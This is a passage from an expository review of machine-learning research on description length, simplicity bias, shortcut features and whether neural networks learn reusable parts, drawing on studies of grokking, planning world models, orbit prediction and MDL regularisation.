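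The coefficient grew during training, so the models became *less* compressible. A language model early in training has a short description because it has learned little. Comparing description lengths is therefore informative about generalisation only if the models fit their training data equally well.

### Grokking

Grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and generalises much later, allows such a comparison within a single training run. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues trained small transformers on modular arithmetic in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*. In their example, the network answered every training question correctly after a few hundred steps but did not generalise until about 100,000 steps.

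Researchers measured a network's complexity throughout training by simplifying its weights as far as possible while keeping the training loss within a set tolerance. They rounded the weights, replaced weight matrices with simpler approximations, and measured the size of the result after compressing it with gzip. Without the simplification, random noise in the weights made the compressed files more than ten times larger and hid nearly all the change in complexity during training.

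Complexity rose while the network memorised and fell as it began to generalise. Networks trained without weight decay also memorised, but their complexity stayed high and they never generalised. Training accuracy was perfect before and after complexity fell, so in this case the shorter of two descriptions with the same training accuracy predicted new cases better.

A fall in complexity around the time of generalisation does not establish that the fall *causes* generalisation. Weight decay could push the network towards a shorter solution, which then generalises. Alternatively, a general solution could develop first, after which weight decay removes the redundant memorised answers. Under both accounts, complexity would fall around the time of generalisation, and neither change would happen without weight decay. To separate them, an experimenter would have to change the network's complexity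 without otherwise changing how it learns, or show that either the fall in complexity or the general solution reliably comes first.

### Short networks and reusable parts

These measurements are good evidence that networks which generalise can have descriptions far shorter than their lists of weights. They cannot prove that a network has no short description, because a long code may only mean that the coding method was inefficient. Geffner's claim about compactness is therefore easier to support than to refute for neural networks.

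Description length is much weaker evidence about reusable parts. The prequential code, like P(f), depends only on a network's predictions and not on how its weights are organised. In Lotfi and colleagues' code, a single stored number can shift weights throughout the network. The local learning coefficient is one exponent for all the weights, and gzip gives one file size. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) states that its prequential measure concerns predictive compression and not information at the level of representations.

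The shortest description may be less reusable than a longer one. In the corridor with one package, the most compact model would score better on an accurate measure of description length than the model that still works when a second package appears.

Of these studies, Lotfi and colleagues' experiment with trained starting weights comes closest to measuring reuse. Starting from an ImageNet network lowered the upper limit on CIFAR10 error from 58.2% to 35.1%, so the ImageNet network contained information that made a good CIFAR10 classifier easier to describe. But the code could use the whole ImageNet network, and its length does not show whether the improvement came from a separate part of that network or whether that part carried over unchanged. Both tasks also involved classifying photographs, which makes this a much easier test than adding a package to the corridor.

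## When the shortest fit is a shortcut

The shortest model of the one-package corridor fails when a second package appears, and trained networks can fail in a similar way. Suppose a network learns to sort photographs into water birds and land birds, and most of the water birds in the training set are in front of water. A rule about the background takes far fewer bits than a rule about beaks, feet and feathers. It labels most of the photographs correctly but mislabels a duck on a lawn.

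The background is a shortcut, a feature that is easy to describe and predicts the label in training but fails elsewhere. The bird's body is a sound feature because it still predicts the label when the background changes. The Occam bound does not rule out shortcuts because it applies only to new photographs from the same source.

### Networks that use only the simplest feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data sets in which any one of many features was enough to determine the label. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of cuts needed to separate the two classes. The simplest feature was positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut separated them. Along each complex feature, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cuts.

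Each example had one simple feature and 49 complex ones. To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced a feature's value in each test example with the value from another example chosen at random. Scrambling the simple feature this way reduced the networks to guessing, while scrambling all the complex features at once made no difference, even when there were 249 of them.

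They found the same with images that had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. One of these networks reached 95.4% on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

In another data set, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while the complex features, now with seven bands, could still give 100%. Small networks relied on the simple feature anyway and got about 95% of new examples right. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones perfectly from the same number of examples. A bias towards simple features can therefore reduce accuracy even on new data from the same source. These data sets are artificial, though, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the effect is as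 extreme elsewhere.

### How many examples a better feature needs

The two-part code gives one account of when a learner should give up a shortcut. Suppose the background rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and matches the label in 89% of photographs. Encoding the labels with its help then takes 0.5 bits per photograph more than a perfect predictor would need. A rule about the bird's body takes 6,000 bits but is right 98.7% of the time, so its excess is only 0.1 bits. For N photographs, the totals are

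shortcut: 1,000 + 0.5N  
sound rule: 6,000 + 0.1N

The sound rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.4 bits on each photograph, so its total description is shorter after 5,000/0.4 = 12,500 photographs.

A third rule may predict the training labels even better by using clues such as marks left by each photographer's camera. Suppose it takes 16,000 bits and has no excess.

| Photographs | Shortcut | Sound rule | Rule that uses every clue |
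|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,500 | 6,500 | 16,000 |
| 12,500 | 7,250 | 7,250 | 16,000 |
| 50,000 | 26,000 | 11,000 | 16,000 |
| 100,000 | 51,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 200,000 | 101,000 | 26,000 | 16,000 |

The sound rule gives the shortest total description only between 12,500 and 100,000 photographs. Beyond that, MDL selects a rule that may fail with a new camera.

The same arithmetic may explain why Shah and colleagues' networks kept using a feature that was right only 95% of the time. That feature determined the label for 90% of examples and gave no information about the other 10%, so encoding the labels with it takes 0.1 extra bits per example. Switching to the complex features would have shortened the total description only if they added less than 0.1 bits per training example to the description of the model. Shah and colleagues did not measure description lengths, so we don't know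 whether the complex features met that condition.

### A test with coloured digits

Tom Marty and colleagues tested this account on neural networks in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. The networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. The digit's shape was the sound feature. Each image also had a colour and, in some experiments, a watermark of 32 black or white pixels along the right edge.

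The images came from two environments, one with red high digits and green low digits, and the other with the colours reversed. In the first scenario, 75% of images came from one environment, so colour alone predicted 75% of the labels. The digit's shape predicted all the labels but was harder to learn.

In the second scenario, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. Marty and colleagues also flipped 15% of the labels before choosing the colours, which limited predictions from the digit's shape to 85% accuracy. Each environment had its own set of 50 watermarks. A network that memorised all 100 could identify the environment and then use the colour to predict every label correctly, including the flipped ones.

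They predicted the point at which a network would switch features as follows.

1. Shuffle all features except one across the training images, so that a network can learn only from that feature.
2. Train networks on larger and larger samples of these images, and use prequential coding to estimate the length of the final network.
3. Measure the average number of bits per label that this network needs on the original, unshuffled data.
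4. For each number of examples, add the two costs and find the feature with the lowest total.

The candidates also included partly trained networks, because a rough rule about digit shapes can give a shorter total description than a precise one when there are few examples.

To find when networks actually switched features, the researchers trained ordinary networks on the original data and then shuffled one feature at a time in the test images. A network relied more on the feature whose shuffling reduced accuracy more. Across all versions of the task, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. Making colour less reliable led networks to switch to the digit's shape earlier, and adding more watermarks to memorise delayed the switch away from shape.

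More data therefore had opposite effects in the two scenarios. In the first, it moved networks from relying on colour to relying on the digit's shape. In the second, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data, then fell as networks learned the watermarks. The networks with the most data were the most accurate on images like those in training, but their method would not work on images with new watermarks. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of data can sometimes keep a network from learning unreliable clues. This would be hard to do in practice, because choosing the limit requires knowing which feature is reliable.

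The high correlation is good evidence for the trade-off, but only in a simple setting. All the networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, and they switched between features more gradually than the theory predicts. The estimates of description length came from the learning curves of the same kind of network. The experiment therefore shows that networks tend to use features they can learn from few examples. Those features need not have short descriptions in a language chosen independently of the network.

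The length of a description depends on the learner, so earlier training can change it. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data lets a model describe complex features in fewer bits. In the bird example, if pretraining cut the sound rule from 6,000 bits to 3,000, the model would switch to it after 5,000 photographs instead of 12,500.

### Tasks that the usual bias does not suit

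A preference for simple functions can also be wrong for a task that has no shortcut. Teney, Jiang and colleagues studied this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) by changing the activation function, which each unit of a network applies to its summed input. The common choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Earlier work had found that ReLU is largely responsible for networks' simplicity bias.

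Teney and colleagues replaced ReLU with an adjustable curve made of about 50 straight segments. They repeatedly trained a network with the curve fixed, then adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on examples the network had not trained on. If ReLU already suited a task, the best curve should have been only slightly better than ReLU.

Learning the activation function offered almost no improvement in classifying four standard sets of small images. Starting from ReLU, the procedure produced a slightly smoother version of ReLU that many networks already use. On 16 data sets of tables, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which predict through a series of yes/no questions. The learned curves closed this gap, mostly by letting networks compute functions with sharper jumps. Such jumps are common in tables, where changing the day of the week, for example, can change the answer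 completely. But the best level of complexity varied, and for some tables a simple function was best.

Learned curves also helped on arithmetic. In one task, networks learned to add numbers modulo 27 about ten times faster. On images that combined a digit with a photograph, a suitable curve made networks rely more on the photograph, but with enough training they still came to rely mainly on the digit.

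These results count against only one measure of simplicity. Teney and colleagues measured how much a network's output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples, so simple functions in their sense are smooth. Addition modulo 27 is far from smooth, but a very short program can compute it. A learner that preferred short programs might do well on this task.

Work on tables supports this reply. *TabPFN* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer on artificial tables, many of them generated by random causal models, favoring models with few variables and parameters. Given a new table, the transformer predicts the missing labels without further training. It clearly outperformed boosted trees, which combine many decision trees, on 18 small data sets. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a successor that ranks first overall on seven benchmarks, although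 more conventional networks, tuned for each data set, still do best on very large tables. So a preference for simplicity can work well on tables if the measure of simplicity suits them. The comparisons do not show how much that preference contributed, because the method differs from ordinary training in many other ways.

The best bias can also differ between tests on the same kind of data. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) varied the simplicity bias of CLIP, a family of networks trained to match images with captions. Versions with a stronger bias were more accurate on images from new sources but less resistant to images altered slightly to fool them.

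Transformers show a similar pattern. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that learned curves helped a lot on arithmetic and other algorithmic tasks, but only a little on English text and somewhat more on computer code. A curve learned for one algorithmic task often made a transformer worse at another. The models were tiny by current standards, and the differences might disappear with more data.

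### What varied data changes

More varied data can make a rule based on a sound feature the shorter fit. If new photographs show birds in more varied places, so that the background matches the label only 68% of the time, the shortcut's excess rises to 0.9 bits per photograph. The sound rule then becomes the shorter fit after 6,250 photographs instead of 12,500.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied this effect in transformers. In one experiment, each training sequence consisted of balls drawn from one of D urns, and the transformer had to predict the next ball. It could memorise the contents of all D urns and work out which one it was seeing. Alternatively, it could estimate the proportions from the balls drawn so far, which also works for a new urn. They modelled the transformer's choice with the formula

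log-odds of memorising = γN<sup>1−α</sup>ΔL − ln 2 · (K<sub>M</sub><sup>β</sup> − K<sub>G</sub><sup>β</sup>)

Here N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training sequences. K<sub>M</sub> and K<sub>G</sub> are the compressed sizes of programs for memorising and for the general method. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ to the transformers' predictions.

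Adding urns lengthens the memorised list and reduces its predictive advantage, so both terms move the transformer towards the general method. With an intermediate number of urns, transformers first used the general method and later switched to memorising. The amount of training before this switch grew faster than the number of urns. The formula closely matched the transformers' behaviour, including under conditions not used to fit it. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a simplified model. With 10 training tasks, the error on test data rose during training, but with 100 it fell steadily. However, Wurgaft and colleagues drew the new urns in their tests from the same distribution as the training urns, so the results do not show that transformers can handle new kinds of task.

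Adding a new source of data can also create a shortcut. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from either one hospital or two, then tested them on patients from both. They measured accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients at each hospital and recorded the lowest of the four figures. Adding the second hospital's X-rays lowered this figure in 43% of 108 comparisons.

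This happens because hospitals have different disease rates, and networks can easily tell which hospital an X-ray comes from. In one collection, 40% of the X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 6% in another. In an equal mixture of the two, recognising the hospital shortens the description by about 0.13 bits per label, but it gives no saving within a single hospital. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where the lowest figure fell, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis matched a guess based on the hospital and fell for the others. Equalising the disease rates often helped, but not always.

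Varied data therefore favours a sound feature only if the variation makes the shortcuts less predictive. More corridors with one package each would not have been enough for the learner in the corridor.

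## Whether neural networks build reusable parts

A reusable part of a network is a single mechanism that serves many inputs or tasks. If a network has one mechanism for addition, training that improves its sums in physics problems should improve its sums in accounting too. If it has a separate mechanism for each subject, the improvement is limited to physics. Both networks might answer every test question correctly, so researchers cannot distinguish them by accuracy alone.

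Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, call a representation *fractured* when disconnected mechanisms do the same job in different contexts. They call it *entangled* when things that should be independent affect one another. For example, neurons that change a person's hair colour in a generated image might also change the foliage behind them. The ideal is a *unified factored* representation, with one mechanism for each ability and no interference between them.

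### Modules that interact sparsely

Goyal and Bengio want the architecture to encourage reusable parts. In a passage that Geffner quotes, they suggest that generalisation to new kinds of cases comes from "an efficient factorization of knowledge into recomposable pieces". One design with this aim, recurrent independent mechanisms (RIMs), divides a network's internal state among several slots, each of which interacts with only a few others at a time.

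Geffner objects that appealing to sparse interactions doesn't replace a language that has a clear meaning and can express the possible interactions. In Blocksworld, for example, suppose each slot stores what one block is standing on. With three blocks, there are three slots, each with three possible values: the table or one of the other two blocks. Adding a fourth block, D, adds a slot, but it also adds the value "on block D" to every existing slot, and those slots have never had to represent it. In STRIPS, on(A, D) is another atom that is true or false, and the rules already cover it.

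Planning is a good place to test this disagreement because researchers know the correct rules and can check exactly what a network has learned.

### Transformers that track the effects of actions

*From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) trained transformers on sequences of actions from five planning domains. Each action, such as stack(A, B), is one token, and the transformer predicts whether it is possible after the actions before it. Extra tokens at the start list the atoms that are true, and extra tokens at the end are queries about which atoms are true by then. The data don't describe the states in between.

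The main change to the standard design was in attention, the operation that determines how much each position takes from earlier ones. Standard attention compares all earlier positions at once and relies on added information about their order. *Stick-breaking* attention works backwards from the most recent position, and each position takes a share of whatever weight is left:

weight of position j = score of j × product of (1 − score of k) over all positions k between j and the current one

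If the last three actions, starting with the most recent, have scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.04. This weighting suits STRIPS, where an atom's current value depends only on the last action that changed it.

The table shows the share of sequences each network classified correctly in eight-block Blocksworld and the eight-tile sliding puzzle, averaged over three runs.

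| Attention | Blocksworld, training | Blocksworld, test | Puzzle, training | Puzzle, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stick-breaking, no position encodings | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Standard, sinusoidal position encodings | 99.4% | 23.7% | 99.9% | 25.3% |
| Standard, rotary position encodings | 99.8% | 36.3% | 99.8% | 40.2% |

The test sequences use the same blocks and tiles as the training sequences, but they begin from new states and have up to 200 actions instead of 50. Training sequences mix possible and impossible actions equally, whereas a test sequence has at most one impossible action, at the end. A sequence counts as correct only if the network is right about every action in it.

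Length seems to explain nearly all the errors of the sinusoidal version. The number of actions varies uniformly from 0 to 200, so about a quarter of the test sequences are no longer than the longest training sequence. The sinusoidal version scored between 24% and 28% in four domains. It scored 51% in the fifth, a maze, where the longest test sequence was only twice as long as the longest training sequence, so half of the test sequences had a familiar length. We would expect these scores from a network that gets almost every sequence of familiar length right and almost every longer one wrong.

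Núñez-Molina and colleagues also extracted STRIPS rules from the trained networks. After each action in a sequence, they queried the network about every atom to get a complete state. They then compared the states before and after each action to find its preconditions and effects. When they used short sequences, a standard planning program could use the rules from any of the three kinds of network to solve every test problem in four domains and 98% of the problems in the maze. When they used long sequences, the planner still solved at least 93% of problems in every domain with rules from stick-breaking networks, but between 0% and 32% with rules from the standard networks.

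The standard transformers had therefore learned what each action does, but they could apply that knowledge only to lengths seen in training, while the extracted rules apply to any length.

None of these networks had to reuse anything across objects. Eight-block Blocksworld has 128 actions, and the architecture doesn't connect the token for stack(A, B) with the token for stack(C, D). A ninth block would need tokens the network had never seen. Núñez-Molina and colleagues got a general rule for stacking by replacing A and B with variables after training.

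They also tried building more of the answer into the architecture. Their *STRIPS Transformer* has one attention head for each atom, and its weights directly represent which atoms are preconditions or effects of each action. They proved that with the right weights it classifies every sequence correctly, but training often failed to find those weights. In eight-block Blocksworld, the STRIPS Transformer's average test accuracy was 28.6%, compared with 99.8% for the stick-breaking transformer. Its accuracy rose to 99.6% when a single token stood for the whole starting state and the data contained only 100 such states.

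With 100 starting states, adding the questions at the end of each sequence raised the stick-breaking transformer's test accuracy from 87.1% to 98.5%, even though they gave it more to predict. Núñez-Molina and colleagues suggest that asking about each atom encourages the network to track the atoms separately.

### A network with slots for objects

DIAS, the neural network that learns action schemas, is designed to reuse what it learns across objects. In *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning*, Reiter, Gebler and Geffner (2026) give it the state before an action, the action's name and the state after. The states are lists of atoms with known predicates, but DIAS has to infer which objects the action involved.

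1. It represents each transition as a graph. The objects are nodes, and labelled edges show which atoms are true and which ones change. A graph neural network turns each object into a list of numbers.
2. Each action name has five slots. DIAS fills them with the objects that best match what it has learned to look for, and it can switch off slots it doesn't need.
3. For each action name, one table gives the probability that an atom about the objects in the slots is a precondition, becomes true or becomes false.
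4. DIAS applies the table to the selected objects and predicts the next state. Gradient descent adjusts the table, the slots and the graph network to reduce the error.
5. After training, the entries with a probability above one half form an ordinary STRIPS schema.

The table refers to slots and never to particular objects, so what DIAS learns from one pair of blocks applies to every pair.

Reiter and colleagues trained DIAS on one small problem in each of 14 domains and tested the schemas on three larger problems, with ten runs per domain. Given only the names of the actions, DIAS learned nine domains exactly in every run. It learned Hanoi and Logistics in nine runs each and Sokoban in two. In Sokoban, random play again got stuck too often to be informative.

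In the failed Logistics run, DIAS learned a rule that unloading a package requires a second location in the city besides the airport. That condition always held in the training problem but not in the larger ones. As with the one-package corridor, a single training problem can make an accidental feature look like a rule, even when the network has the right kind of parts.

DIAS never learned Satellite, a domain about taking pictures from space. Most Satellite actions change something, but calibrating an already calibrated instrument or retaking a picture does not. In the training data, 78% of the picture-taking actions and 11% of the calibrations had no effect. DIAS can explain such a step by assuming that a precondition wasn't met, so these steps never count as evidence against an incorrect precondition. It therefore learned, for example, that only an uncalibrated instrument can be calibrated.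 Reiter and colleagues changed the domain so that every action has an effect. DIAS then learned it in all ten runs when the data included every object involved. It still failed in every run when the data contained only action names, because it missed some preconditions about objects that the action doesn't change.

The learned schemas are reusable but not short. Across all domains, the original schemas contain 8 negative preconditions about things that can change and 79 preconditions about fixed relations, while DIAS's versions contain averages of 915 and 1,264. DIAS's training favours as many preconditions as the data allow, because the data contain no impossible actions that could reveal a missing one. In a comparison over 70 runs, 56 runs produced exactly the right domain with this preference and 12 did without it. A preference for few effects helped less, since 43 runs succeeded without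 it. As with SIFT, the language accounts for most of the generalisation. A general preference for brevity would have favoured fewer preconditions, whereas favouring more improved the results.

Reiter and colleagues also built a version closer to RIMs, which partially tests Geffner's objection. It keeps the slots and preconditions but replaces the table of effects with a small neural network that predicts the effects from the current state. DIAS learned the domain exactly in 110 of 140 runs, and the neural version did so in 82. The neural version never learned Driverlog, Logistics or Spanner, but it succeeded in five Sokoban runs, compared with two for DIAS.

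The RIM-like version also worked with more blocks than it had seen in training, because its slots select objects and its inputs are still true/false atoms. So a network can reuse what it learns even when the effects aren't in STRIPS form, though the STRIPS form made success more likely. Reiter and colleagues used the DIAS settings for both versions, and the STRIPS version's advantage might be smaller if they had tuned the settings for each. Only the STRIPS version produces schemas that a planner can use efficiently.

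Both versions need someone to supply the right predicates and accurate states. When an average of one randomly chosen atom per step had the wrong value, DIAS no longer learned Blocksworld, Driverlog, Logistics, Spanner or Visitall exactly in any of five runs. This is a serious obstacle to using DIAS on images, where errors are common.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

General-purpose networks have no parts designed to represent the right concepts, so they must develop those concepts during training. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer develops the concepts of Newtonian mechanics by learning to predict orbits. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

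They then trained the network a little further on small data sets from new tasks and examined how it extrapolated, a method they call an *inductive bias probe*. If the network already computes the masses, velocities and relative positions that determine an orbit, it should use them in a new task that depends on them.

After further training on 1% of the true gravitational forces in our solar system, the model predicted the other forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then searched for formulas that matched its predictions in five separate samples. They found five different formulas, three of which did not contain the distance between the planet and the sun. When they gave a learner the true masses and positions, the same search found Newton's law every time.

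The five formulas are strong evidence that the transformer was not applying one law to all the samples. They need not mean that it contains five laws, because a search for a formula that matches poor predictions can return almost anything.

Little in the training data required the transformer to represent forces. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet moves in an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler described before Newton. A network that continues the ellipse can predict the next position without calculating a force. A separate part for the force, like a function in Elmoznino and colleagues' programs, is worth having only if it has several uses in predicting the data, and predicting single orbits is just one use.

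*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that architecture also contributed to the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of random numbers, so neighbouring positions started out as unrelated as distant ones. A network needs accurate distances to calculate gravity accurately, but even after 20 billion tokens of training, the best linear estimate of a position from these numbers had an R² of only about 0.86.

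Liu and colleagues made three changes:

- They gave the transformer the coordinates themselves instead of bins.
- They added noise to the earlier positions during training, which kept small errors from building up when the network predicted many steps ahead.
- They limited how far back the transformer could look.

With the first two changes, the transformer fitted ellipses when given a long history of positions. When given only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of forces. In Newtonian mechanics, over short time steps, the current and previous positions are enough to determine the next one. Two or three neighbouring points are a poor basis for fitting an ellipse, so calculating the force becomes the easier method.

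The short view is a restriction bias, and choosing it requires knowing that the laws of motion are local in time. Liu and colleagues' task was also simpler: it had one planet, a fixed sun and the same strength of gravity in every orbit. Their result is good evidence that the architecture can determine which of two equally accurate methods a transformer learns. Finding forces in the transformer's activations is weaker evidence of reuse than success on Vafa and colleagues' probe would be, because a network can represent a quantity for one task without using it in another.

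### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre as inputs and outputs the pixel's colour. Plotting one neuron's activity at every pixel shows exactly what that neuron contributes.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the program made new ones by randomly changing the networks that generated them. One series of choices led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but new random weights, to reproduce the skull, which it did almost perfectly.

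In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the final output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network opens and closes the mouth while the rest of the skull stays intact, whereas changing any weight in the trained network distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

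Changing the weights in this way comes close to the test of reuse described at the start of this section, because if one mechanism draws both sides of the skull, altering it changes both sides together. However, P(f) is the same for both networks.

One objection is that the trained network might contain orderly features spread over several neurons. Kumar and colleagues looked for such features with a standard statistical method and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the Picbreeder network's output still changed in meaningful ways.

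The cause of the difference is harder to identify. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so later versions inherited the symmetry. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted only to the finished picture. Kumar and colleagues mention an earlier study that evolved networks towards a fixed Picbreeder image, without people selecting images along the way. Those networks were also much larger than the originals, which suggests that aiming directly at one target may matter more than using gradient descent. The training data may matter as well, since a network that only draws one skull gains nothing from being easy to modify. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether training on many skulls would produce more orderly parts.

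In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) showed that gradient descent can produce more regular representations if the training objective rewards them. They added a second network, a *unified factored organizer* (UFO), that learns to compress and reconstruct the first network's activity. The first network is trained both to do its task and to keep its activity easy to compress. When networks were trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, their neurons followed the butterfly's symmetry much more closely, while the picture stayed nearly the same.

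Sheppard and colleagues also tested the method on grokking, using division modulo 97. In a typical run with weight decay alone, a transformer answered the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to answer new ones. With the best version of the organizer added, the median transformer needed about a twelfth as many steps, not counting the work of training the organizer. The speed-up makes it more plausible that regular representations help with generalisation, but the new questions were of the same kind as the training questions. They leave open whether the method also helps networks learn further tasks.

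### How the test affects the answer

Work on the board game Othello shows that different tests of reuse can lead to different conclusions about similar networks. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which researchers trained a transformer only on lists of legal moves and found that its activations contained the state of the board, which looks like a reusable part. Later analysis of how the transformer worked found many narrow rules instead of the single rule a person would use for capturing pieces anywhere on the board. For example, one rule updates three particular squares when a player has just moved to A4 and two of those squares are occupied.

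Vafa and colleagues applied their probe to Othello by inventing tasks in which each board has an arbitrary yes/no label. They trained a network on a few examples and measured two things:

- how often it gives the same answer to two lists of moves that lead to the same board;
- how often it gives different answers to lists that lead to different boards.

A transformer already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.703 on the first measure and 0.624 on the second. A transformer that learned the same small tasks from scratch scored 0.708 and 0.843. Learning to predict moves had therefore given the first transformer no useful tendency to rely on the state of the board.

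A further experiment suggests why. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the board and found that even incorrect reconstructions often allowed exactly the same moves as the real board. The original task requires only enough information to determine the legal moves, which two different boards can share. As with the orbits, the networks learned little beyond what the training task required.

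The architecture also made a difference. In a simpler test, an agent moves along a line with five positions. LSTMs, an older type of network that updates a fixed-size memory after each step, scored 0.782 and 0.921 on the two measures, while transformers scored 0.483 and 0.677. The measures also seem to matter in practice, because the networks that scored better on them were better at learning new tasks about the Othello board, such as judging which colour has more pieces.

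### Language models

For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mainly on evidence of inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but gave a total of ten for three chickens, two ducks and four geese, also in all three attempts. If one mechanism did all the adding, the kind of object should not matter. GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list, but failed to do the same with the words of a sentence.

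The word example is less convincing than the animal one. Changing "I" to "you" makes the next word, "am", ungrammatical, so GPT-4o may have not followed part of the instruction in order to keep the sentence correct. Each question was also tried only three times, and both models are now well behind the best ones. GPT-4 already got the animal example right.

Kumar and colleagues reply that a model can stop making such mistakes while remaining just as fractured, because more training may give it a good mechanism for each context. The two skulls show that this is possible. Good behaviour therefore cannot refute their hypothesis, and testing it requires examining the models' internals.

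Some of that evidence points to a mixture of methods. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by estimating the size of the answer. A model can use several methods for one sum and still have reusable parts, provided it uses the same methods for every sum, whatever the subject. It would be fractured if it used different mechanisms for sums about pencils and sums about chickens.

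*Lifted State Hypothesis in Language Models* (2026) calls an internal state *lifted* when a model uses the same value in every episode of a certain type, though the strength of its contribution may vary. The word comes from planning, where a lifted rule has variables in place of particular objects. If a state for addition is lifted, changing its value should affect sums about pencils, chickens and money alike. Under this definition, there can be more than one way to divide a model's activity into lifted states.

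## Training methods that reward short descriptions

Ordinary training rewards a network for fitting its examples and at most adds a penalty on large weights, so any preference for short descriptions is a by-product. In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed rewarding short descriptions more directly, by adding the description length of the weights to the quantity that training minimises.

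A training method that rewards short descriptions can fail in two ways. The objective may give a better score to a network that generalises badly than to one that generalises well, or it may rank networks correctly while the search never gets near the best one. Comparing the score of a good hand-built network with the scores of the networks that training finds helps to tell these failures apart.

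### Counting the bits in a small network

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) studies recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. The networks had to predict the next symbol in six artificial languages. The simplest language contains strings such as aaabbb, with as many b's as a's. Others contain matched brackets, nested sums of 1s, or English sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

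Their encoding lists a network's units, with the activation function and bias of each, and then its connections. It writes every weight as a fraction, with a sign, a numerator and a denominator. A weight of 0.1, written as 1/10, takes far fewer bits than the smaller weight 0.02234, written as 1117/50,000.

Standard penalties favour smaller weights, however many digits those weights have. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, and the L2 penalty adds up their squares. In principle, a network could therefore store a whole training text in the digits of one small weight without raising either penalty much. This doesn't contradict Musat's theorem relating weight norm to program length, because Musat assumes that every weight is a multiple of a fixed step, so a small weight can't have extra digits.

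To test the objectives separately from the search, Abudy and colleagues started every run with a network that gave exactly the right probabilities. A genetic algorithm then made random changes to copies of the network and kept the copies with better scores, for up to 25,000 generations. The table shows how far, in percent, the final network's loss on test strings was above the lowest possible loss. In the runs without a penalty, networks could grow to at most three times the length of the starting network.

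| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| English fragment | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

(The test set is finite, so a slightly negative figure is possible.)

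With L1, L2 or no penalty, the search moved from the correct network to one that fitted the training strings better and the test strings worse. With MDL, it stayed at or near the correct network, and for the first three languages the final network had the same number of bits as the starting one.

In two of the other languages, MDL also replaced a perfect network with a shorter, slightly worse one, the same trade-off as with the photographs of birds. For the language with two kinds of bracket, it replaced a network of 579 bits with one of 327. The shorter network needed only about 9 more bits to encode the 500 training strings, so the total length fell by 243 bits, but its predictions on test strings were no longer exact. If the difference stayed at 9 bits per 500 strings, the 579-bit network would have the shorter total only after about 14,000 strings. For the English fragment, the network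 shrank from 870 bits to 414 and gave zero probability to some words that can occur.

The test is also a weaker measure of structural generalisation than it appears. Abudy and colleagues included strings with more than a thousand a's, but they weighted each string by its probability in the language. Strings with more than 20 a's make up less than 0.1% of the total weight, so the loss mostly reflects short strings.

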